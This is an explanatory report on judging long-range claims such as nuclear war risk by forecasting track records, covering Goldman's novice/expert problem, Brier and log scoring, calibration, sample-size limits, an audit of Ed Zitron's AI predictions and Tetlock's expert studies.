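# Using forecasting records to judge claims that cannot yet be tested

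## Why people look at forecasting records

A forecasting record, or track record, is all the checkable forecasts that a person, group or method has made, together with their outcomes. People usually use it to decide whose next forecast to trust. For example, a farmer who has compared two weather services for a year can choose the more accurate one when planning the harvest. People also use records to judge claims that nobody will be able to check for decades, such as a forecast of the climate in 2100 or of the odds that a civilisation destroys itself. The record then covers only other, earlier forecasts, so people have to decide how relevant those are to the distant claim.

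Informed people disagree about the chance of a nuclear war within the next hundred years, and their estimates cannot yet be tested. In Hellman and Cerf's *An existential discussion* (2021), Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who later studied nuclear risk, contrasts the views of two former US secretaries of defense. James Schlesinger said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity", which is sensible advice only if deterrence can keep working. Robert McNamara held that human fallibility and nuclear weapons, combined indefinitely, "will destroy nations". Both men held the same office, so that credential does not help an outsider choose between them. Waiting does not help either, because thirty more years of peace would not refute McNamara, and a war would settle the question too late for the answer to be useful.

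Hellman's remedy was to put a number on the risk. He ruled out 10% a year as too high because the world had gone about sixty years under deterrence without a nuclear weapon being used in war. He ruled out 0.1% a year as too low because it would mean expecting present policies to last about a thousand years, through some ten crises as bad as Cuba in 1962 and a hundred lesser ones. That left roughly 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. Small yearly risks add up, so 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, and even 0.1% comes to nearly 10%. Bunn (2026) makes the same point in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*.

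Other informed people give different estimates. The physicist David Gross now puts the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year, which implies an even chance of one within about 34 years (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2026). For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 people with excellent forecasting records for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median forecaster 1%. Over the same 21 years, Hellman's rate works out at about 19% and Gross's at about 35%. The definitions of nuclear war differ somewhat, but not enough to explain so wide a gap.

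Sixty years without harm would be unsurprising whether the true risk were 1% a year or 0.1%, so history is only weak evidence about which is right. The world would get through sixty years unharmed about 55% of the time at the higher risk and about 94% of the time at the lower one.

### Five ways to choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the standard treatment of the outsider's problem, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the expert's expertise (including credentials), the expert's interests and biases, and the expert's track record.

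Experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to use, though they are the obvious place to start. Much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. Few voters, for example, can judge a claim about how reliably a launch order travels down a chain of command. A novice can still notice when one side answers every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, which is some evidence that the first side knows more. Goldman concedes that this evidence is weak, because a skilled debater can give the same impression.

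Counting heads looks safer, and here Goldman does a small calculation. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Hearing that she accepts it should multiply the odds in its favour by 80/20, or 4. A second expert, equally good and working independently, multiplies them by 4 again, making 16. But suppose the second is a disciple who would agree with her whether she was right or wrong. The multiplier for his agreement is then

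P(he agrees, given that she accepts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(he agrees, given that she accepts the claim and it is false) = 1,

and his vote adds nothing, however many true things he believes. What counts is whether he would have caught her mistake. Specialists in nuclear risk read the same histories of the same near misses, so ten of them in agreement carry less weight than ten separate investigations would. Credentials have a similar weakness, since a degree certifies that established members of a field found the candidate's methods and beliefs acceptable.

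Experts' interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. This sort of evidence helps only a little on nuclear deterrence. One might trust McNamara somewhat more because he spoke against a policy he had once administered, but a bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

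### Why Goldman rates the record highly

Goldman writes that an expert's past record may be the novice's "best source of evidence". But checking the expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right answers, which a novice by definition does not know.

His answer is that a statement is esoteric only from a particular standpoint, and standpoints change with time. In the year 2000, to use his example, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If somebody keeps making statements of this kind that turn out right once everyone can check them, the novice may infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is. Similarly, a customer who cannot say what is wrong with an air conditioner can tell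 when it starts running again.

Goldman argues that luck is unlikely to explain a good record, because many of these questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor picks one medicine out of thousands, and someone guessing at random would rarely pick the one that works. A good record can also give us reason to trust the people a forecaster has trained or vouches for. This strengthens other kinds of evidence, such as credentials, which mean more when the people who grant them have been right about things anyone could see.

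Goldman acknowledges that novices seldom know an expert's record, and that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look it up.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, sees a more basic problem with judging experts by their records. New brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the old ones needed replacing. In the disputes people care most about, the experts also disagree about what counted as a success. Economists and epidemiologists still argue over what the COVID lockdowns achieved, and researchers have not settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality. Levy adds that when a record is plain enough for anyone to read, people have usually read it already and the dispute is over.

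This objection is strong against records made of vague claims and disputed results. It is weaker against a forecast that names an event and a date and whose outcome nobody disputes. But such events may not be closely related to the question one wanted answered.

Huang, in *Track Records*, raises a different worry, that a record can mislead even when it is public and contains no errors. In her computer simulation, a community of scientists tries to estimate a coin's bias. Each tosses the coin and also, to varying degrees, adopts the opinions of those whose predictions have scored best so far. These communities ended up less accurate than ones in which each scientist relied on her own tosses. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck and others copied them. Soon everyone's opinions were so alike that the best judge could no longer be identified from the scores. Accuracy improved a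 great deal when the scientists waited until the 51st toss to consult the records. A coin is a very simple subject, but it still seems safe to conclude that short records can mislead.

### The terms

A *probability forecast* gives a number for how likely a definite event is, as in "a 70% chance of rain in Santa Fe tomorrow". A *settled question* is one whose outcome is known. An essay on the Cato Institute's site gives an example from 1960, when John F. Kennedy, then running for president, said that "ten, 15, or 20" countries might have a nuclear capability within four years. By the election of November 1964, five had tested a weapon. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and settling it, which is one day for the rain forecast, four years for Kennedy's, and 130 years for a forecast made in 2000 of an eclipse in 2130. In this report, a "long-range" forecast has a horizon of ten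 years or more.

A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 40 of every 1,000 drivers in a city had an accident last year, the base rate is 4%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases being counted, here the drivers of that city. An insurer could count only drivers under 25 and get a different figure. Choosing a reference class is harder for unusual events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out. Nuclear war has almost no past cases to count. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were unsure how to set a base rate for such a rare event, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

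A good forecaster has two qualities. *Calibration* means that her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% before most of the wet days and 5% before most of the dry ones discriminates well. Scoring formulas reward both qualities, but neither can be judged from a single forecast. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three. No war came, but that was the more likely outcome whether he was right or the danger was slight.

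A *superforecaster* is a generalist chosen for top accuracy in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments, of the kind Tetlock's research made famous. The 41 forecasters in the study by Williams and colleagues were superforecasters. A *domain expert* is a specialist in the subject of the question, regardless of forecasting record.

A *worldview* is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works that yields forecasts on many questions. Someone who thinks societies are fragile, for example, will tend to give higher odds to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters than someone who thinks institutions usually cope. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, suggests in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that worldviews may explain why participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated.

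### Three questions that people run together

When people discuss forecasting records, they tend to mix up whether a forecaster is reliable, whether anyone is reliable on that kind of question, and whether the claim is true.

A long enough record is most directly evidence of how reliable the person is, though one still has to ask what they were reliable about. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly proposes that people who do not want to learn economics find the economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when that was a fringe view, and invest where they say. If good reasoning is a general skill, this ought to work to some extent. The gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear experts raises the same question more seriously. Karger, discussing a similar gap over human extinction, allows that the superforecasters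 may not know enough about the subject, and equally that the experts may be biased towards alarm.

There may also be a whole class of questions that nobody can forecast well. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of someone with an excellent record at calling elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The announcement should not change anyone's mind at all, because nothing about elections suggests the skill would carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of human extinction from AI are in the same position. Nuclear forecasts give some reason for the same suspicion. In a pilot study described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), eight forecasters with excellent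 records gave answers to one question that differed by a factor of ten million, so they cannot all have been close.

The political scientist John Mueller (2018) regards the fear of nuclear weapons as an expensive obsession, and the many alarms that came to nothing, including Kennedy's, do count against the people who raised them. But they don't show that the yearly risk of war is small, since a poor forecaster can still be right about the next thing. It is just as wrong to conclude that we can ignore the risk because nobody can forecast it. If nobody is reliable on the chance of nuclear war, low estimates deserve no more trust than high ones, which leaves only whatever direct evidence there is about weapons, crises and the people in charge of them.

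Anyone who wants to use a forecasting record to judge a claim like McNamara's therefore has to collect and score the forecasts, compare the score with what people usually achieve when forecasting that far ahead, and then work out how much a hit or a miss should change an opinion. They need to do this before asking whether the record is relevant to the distant claim at all, and whether it can be used to choose between whole worldviews.

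## Collecting and scoring a record

Kennedy forecast in 1960 that ten, fifteen or twenty countries would soon have a nuclear capacity, and people remember the forecast because it was wrong. It is poor evidence of how well he forecast in general, since people tend to forget the dull forecasts that come true. To judge a forecaster, someone has to collect all of that person's forecasts and choose the rules for grading them before looking up the results.

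### Gathering and settling the forecasts

An audit needs a body of work with clear limits, such as every column a writer published between 2020 and 2024 or every answer someone gave in a tournament. The auditor should collect all the forecasts in it, including the boring ones, and leave out only those excluded by a rule that applies equally to hits and misses.

The auditor then copies down the forecast's exact words and date. The date fixes the horizon and stops a forecaster who changed her mind from getting credit only for her later view. The exact words matter because a small ambiguity can decide the grade. If Kennedy's "nuclear capacity" meant a tested bomb, the right number for 1964 was five, but if it meant the technical means to build one, the number was larger.

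*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test" for the wording of a question, which is that someone who could see the whole future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were, within 5, 10 and 25 years, to officially declare that they had nuclear weapons after at least one verifiable test explosion. That wording is much more precise than Kennedy's phrase, but people could still argue about what made a country a declared nuclear power, so the researchers also scored the forecasts with disputed outcomes changed to see how much the results depended on them.

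The auditor next records the forecaster's stated confidence. Kennedy said there were "indications" this would happen, which could mean 30% or 90%. An auditor can turn such words into numbers, but the numbers would partly reflect the auditor's own judgment. It is safer to record that the forecaster gave no probability, even though the auditor can then count hits and misses but cannot measure calibration.

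Before looking up any outcomes, the auditor writes down which source will settle each question, how close a numerical forecast must come, and what to do when the answer is unclear. The choice of grades can also bias the result. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, a post on the website of the security writer Daniel Miessler, originally used ten grades. Readers noticed that seven of them were varieties of "right", and the next version used five grades.

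Finally, the auditor chooses a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. When Kennedy spoke, four countries had tested a nuclear weapon in fifteen years. The rule "nothing changes" gives four nuclear powers in 1964, one too few. The rule "the trend continues" adds about one more country in four years and gives five, the correct number. Kennedy's lowest number was ten. The auditor should choose the baseline in advance too, because anyone who tries enough rules afterwards can make the same forecaster look either foolish or brilliant.

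### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much of value from studies of old long-range forecasts, which ought to be the best evidence about long-range forecasting because their outcomes can already be checked. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), he read the existing studies and commissioned a new one.

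Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. Another from the same year predicted reliable weather forecasts at some point between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

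Other forecasts were precise but still hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, and people can disagree about where a city ends. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources for checking it gave substantially different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

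Forecasters in these exercises rarely attached probabilities, which Muehlhauser points out makes their accuracy hard to assess even when every outcome is clear. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance and a bad one if they gave each 90%. There was usually no baseline either, because nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time. In most cases nobody had made a firm plan to check the forecasts later, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

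Even perfect records would leave two other problems. Researchers seldom assigned forecasting methods at random, so they could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from the people using it. The forecasts in the studies might also differ from the ones a reader cares about. For example, Muehlhauser's colleagues mostly made quick, loosely worded forecasts about grants, often about things that had never happened before.

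A few of the old forecasts avoid the worst of these problems. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Whether it counts as right depends on how much error the auditor decided beforehand to allow.

### An audit of Ed Zitron's predictions

Anyone auditing a present-day commentator faces the same difficulties and a strong temptation to pick only the forecasts that support their case. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who argues that the AI industry is a bubble, has been the subject of both hand-picked lists of forecasts and a more careful audit.

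On the forum Hacker News, a commenter called simianwords listed statements by Zitron, mostly from 2024, and noted why each had failed. The commenter chose the statements, so the list cannot be used to estimate what share of Zitron's predictions failed. Some replies also disputed the grades. Zitron had written that generative AI could get better only "in a linear fashion", and one reply argued that he was right because benchmark scores do rise in a straight line. He had also written that waiting a year would not fix AI video. Another reply took "fixed" to mean a business that justified its spending, which would make this prediction right as well.

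In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer and essayist Dan Luu tried to avoid hand-picking Zitron's predictions. Luu had seen a similar list on Reddit and suspected that its author was biased. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could prove false, or that were almost certain to come true.

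These choices can determine whether the same prediction counts as a miss, a hit or neither. The Reddit author said Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, and counted this as a miss. Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction was right if taken literally. Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns must always do one or the other.

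Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong on "roughly everything" that could be settled, and that his reasoning was wrong too. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and Google's and Microsoft's grew by about 15% or more in each year. Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should have lost his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.

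The audit has weaknesses, and Luu admits several. One person did the grading, and Luu says that proper grading would need a team of independent raters. After publication, he corrected an entry that he had taken to be about GPT-5 but that was probably about GPT-4.5. ChatGPT's list was also incomplete, so it may have missed predictions that came true. Luu judged that Zitron's wording implied 99.9999% confidence in some cases, but Zitron gave no numbers, and his insults to a chief executive don't show how likely he thought an outcome was.

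Independent raters need their own rules. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Luu's criticism of a 2019 assessment in which 34 people graded forecasts and many chose which ones to skip. If they skipped the forecasts that were hard to grade, the totals do not give the share that came true. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the assessment, found that removing four raters who had left gaps changed none of the results. That does not fully answer the criticism, which was about the whole design.

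Zitron's defenders told Luu that Zitron was only early, but a forecast with a date fails if the event has not happened by then. Luu found that after November 2025 most of Zitron's predictions either could not be proved false or were not yet due. The defenders also said that people who hype AI have been wrong too. Those mistakes matter to anyone choosing between AI's promoters and Zitron, but they do not improve Zitron's own record. Luu had also audited well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions* and found most of their forecasts wrong. When *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about errors since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* objects that the errors Luu documented continue until November 2025.

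Anyone can look up the figures for Meta and Gemini, so any grader would count those predictions as misses. A single percentage for Zitron's whole record would be less reliable because it would depend heavily on which predictions ChatGPT happened to find.

### Two ways to score a probability

Counting hits and misses is the best an auditor can do with forecasts like Zitron's. When forecasters state probabilities, two formulas do better. The Brier score of a forecast is

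(p − x)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is

−ln(p) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

where ln is the natural logarithm. For both scores, the auditor averages over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.3² = 0.09 and a log score of 0.36. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 and 0.69.

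Scoring conventions differ, so scores from different sources may not match. Some authors reverse the signs so that higher is better, and many tournaments report a Brier score twice as large as the one used here.

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 70%, and it worsens to 0.30 if she says 100%. A simpler score, the absolute difference between probability and outcome, is not proper. It rewards exaggeration, because she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

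Even a proper score can fail to encourage honest forecasts if only first place counts. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a football forecasting tournament in his university's mathematics department. With a few matches to go, he replaced his real estimates with more cautious ones to protect his lead. He then noticed that his new numbers were almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along.

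The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens has an infinitely bad log score, however good her other forecasts are.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events in an imaginary country for the coming year. Ana likes to be definite, and Ben is more cautious.

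| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Ana's Brier | Ben's Brier | Ana's log | Ben's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inflation ends the year above 3% | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| 2. The central bank cuts interest rates | No | 10% | 20% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| 3. The opposition changes its leader | No | 10% | 20% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| 4. Parliament passes the budget by June | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
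| 5. The president visits China | No | 10% | 20% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| 6. The country leaves its trade bloc | No | 1% | 20% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
| 7. Unemployment rises | Yes | 90% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| 8. A serving minister goes to prison | No | 1% | 20% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
| 9. The main airport closes for a week | No | 1% | 20% | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.223 |
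| 10. The prime minister resigns | Yes | 1% | 20% | 0.980 | 0.640 | 4.605 | 1.609 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.104** | **0.115** | **0.527** | **0.402** |

After nine events Ana is far ahead on both scores. Then the prime minister resigns, which Ana had given a 1% chance. She keeps a narrow lead on the Brier score but falls well behind on the log score. If she had said 5%, her average log score would have been 0.366 and she would have stayed ahead.

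Neither ranking is a mistake. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for. The log score suits someone who worries about unlikely disasters, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a great deal, while the Brier score suits someone who does not want one event to determine the ranking.

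The log score also reflects how much probability a forecaster gave to the full set of results. Multiplying the probabilities Ben gave to the ten actual outcomes gives about 0.018, and the same calculation for Ana gives about 0.005, so Ben gave the full set about 3.5 times as much probability as Ana did. That is modest evidence in Ben's favour. It depends entirely on the resignation, since Ana was ahead by nearly 6 to 1 on the first nine events.

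### Calibration, uncertainty and discrimination

An average score does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way of splitting the Brier score into parts that do. The auditor puts together all the forecasts that gave the same probability and checks how often those events happened. Then

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

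calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

uncertainty = o (1 − o)

discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, o is the share of all the events that happened, and Σ means the sum over the groups. Group k contains nₖ forecasts that all gave the probability pₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. If the auditor puts different probabilities in one group, such as everything from 60% to 80%, the split is only approximate.

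Ana gave 1% to four events, and one of them, or 25%, happened. That gap of 24 percentage points accounts for most of her calibration error. All of her 90% events happened and none of her 10% events did, so those groups add only a little, bringing the total to 0.029. Four of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Her discrimination is 0.165, so her Brier score is 0.029 + 0.24 − 0.165 = 0.104.

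Ben's calibration error is also 0.029, but he was underconfident, while Ana was overconfident. He gave 70% to three events, and all three happened. His discrimination is 0.154, slightly lower than Ana's, which accounts for her small lead on the Brier score. Uncertainty is the same for both because it depends only on the events.

With ten events, these parts are little more than an illustration, because a group of three or four forecasts can look perfectly or terribly calibrated by chance. A useful split needs dozens of forecasts in each group.

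### Easy questions flatter everyone

Because uncertainty depends only on the events, a forecaster can get a good score by answering easy questions. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning has a Brier score of 0.25. In a dry town where it rains on one day in ten, someone who says 10% every morning scores 0.09, which is better than Ana's or Ben's score and takes no skill.

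Zitron's near-certain prediction about OpenAI raises the same problem. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions at 99% and all of them fail. The average Brier score is 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. If the commentator also makes ninety predictions at 99% that are almost certain to come true, and they all do, the average falls to 0.098. That is a better score than Ana's, even though every prediction people cared about was wrong.

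The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline on the same questions. The *skill score* is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's, so it is 0 for a forecaster who matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Against a baseline that gives every event a 40% chance, Ana's skill score is 0.57 and Ben's is 0.52. This baseline is slightly unfair to them, because nobody could have known in advance that four of the ten events would happen. A fairer baseline would use the share of such events that happened in earlier years.

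Some baselines are much harder to beat than others. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a system for testing AI forecasters, uses prediction market prices as its baseline. People bet on events in these markets, and the price works as a probability. A forecaster who copies the market scores exactly zero, so a positive score means the forecaster knew something the bettors did not.

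Skill scores do not make records on different questions fully comparable. MacKay warns that rescaling scores by the baseline also rescales the differences between forecasters and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events. It is safest to compare people who answered the same questions.

Questions can also be too hard. Nobody can say who will be president in 25 years. Other questions are too easy, since it took no great insight in the 1980s to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Tetlock and colleagues looked for questions between these extremes and chose kinds of event that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

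### How many questions it takes

Suppose that events of a certain kind really do happen 60% of the time. One forecaster says 60% every time and a rival says 50%. When the event happens, the first forecaster gave it 1.2 times as much probability as her rival, so her log score is better by ln(1.2) = 0.182. When it does not happen, her score is worse by 0.223. Her average gain per question is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020

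Someone with no prior opinion about which forecaster is better should give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one forecaster once her total gain reaches ln(20), or about 3.0. At 0.020 per question, that takes about 150 questions. The questions must be independent, meaning the answer to one does not make another more or less likely.

After 150 questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead by luck about one time in nine, and the odds have reached 20 to 1 only about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching those odds takes about 290 questions. Bigger differences between forecasters show up much faster. If the event happens 90% of the time and one forecaster says 90% while the other says 50%, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about eight questions on average.

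Simulations give similar results. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a study by the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated one forecaster who knew the true probability of every event and others whose forecasts were the true probabilities with random errors added. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant by the usual test less than half the time. With 50 questions, the worst forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much error did so about 24% of the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that showing a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 settled questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

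Winning a large tournament is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions. When one forecaster's typical error was 10 percentage points and another's was 15, the better one won their direct comparison about three times in four. But when 300 people took part, with errors ranging from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth best, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many slightly worse ones always erred, by chance, toward what occurred. The effect weakened when nobody in the tournament was nearly perfect, and Aldous accepts that real forecasters read the same news, so their errors are not independent as in his simulations. Even so, the same caution applies to a famous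 prediction by one commentator among thousands.

If organisers have enough time and money, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise them to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Very few public commentators have made 100 checkable predictions with probabilities attached. A long-range forecaster can write 100 forecasts in an afternoon but has to wait ten years or more to score them, and many of the answers will depend on the same few events. Ten forecasts about one country's economy in 2040 may amount to two or three independent questions.

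Showing that someone is overconfident takes a much shorter record than showing whether they forecast better or worse than their rivals. If a person who says "99%" is right 99% of the time, the chance of two or more misses in ten such forecasts is less than half of one percent. Luu makes this argument about Zitron, whose wording allowed for almost no chance of error. A few clear misses are enough to show that his certainty was misplaced.

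## How well people predict, and how accuracy falls with distance

Zitron's overconfidence is ordinary by the standards of experts. Starting in the late 1980s, Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance took place, and about 27% of the events they called certain did not. Judging a commentator's record requires figures like these, which show how often well-informed people are wrong. The figures must also cover similar time horizons, because a score that is poor for next month's events may be excellent for events 25 years away.

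### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His experts were economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth being below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them. Most questions settled within one, three or five years. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The review gives 82,361, probably because it counts the number given to each outcome separately.

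Tetlock's baseline was an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts at the three outcomes, which amounts to giving each a one-third chance. The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee, and the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whom Tetlock used to represent people without special knowledge. The popular account of the study, that the chimpanzee won and so experts are useless, is wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said that using the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

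The worse news for the experts was that simple rules beat them. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same, and that formal statistical models beat everyone. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists combined scores from the book, on which higher is better:

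| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models using past values of several quantities | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| Experts: "foxes" | 0.015 |
| Base rate from the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| The chimpanzee | −0.01 |
| Experts: "hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
| Base rate from the recent past, narrow reference class | −0.025 |
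| Base rate from the recent past, broad reference class | −0.045 |

Forecasts based on recent base rates did worse than chance, while those that extended each country's trend did better than any group of experts. An auditor who wants a demanding baseline for one-to-five-year political forecasts should therefore extend each country's trend.

The names "fox" and "hedgehog" come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to every subject and are very sure of themselves. Foxes draw on many sources, often change direction when explaining a forecast, and are happy to say "maybe". This difference in style predicted accuracy, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. Foxes were also better at changing their minds. After a surprise, they moved about 59% as far as their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

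Some hedgehogs replied that the questions closed too soon, and that they understood the long-run direction of the world even if they missed particular events. Collins points out that hedgehogs believed in many different directions, so only a few of them could be right. But their errors partly cancelled out, so the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs.

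The study may have made experts look worse than they are. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that its questions were severely selected. As Collins explains the objection, Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. He did not ask, for example, whether an economy would grow by a million per cent, a question on which experts would easily beat random guessing. The experts also had little reason to try hard, since they answered anonymously and there was no public winner. But the format does not explain why they did no better inside their own fields than outside them. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge beyond roughly that of an attentive reader of *The Economist* adds little to political forecasts.

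### What the best forecasters can do over a few months

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, tested people's forecasting under favorable conditions. It was one of five university-based teams in a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's first two years, when thousands of volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could update their answers at any time.

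The Good Judgment Project won easily. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) also quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%.

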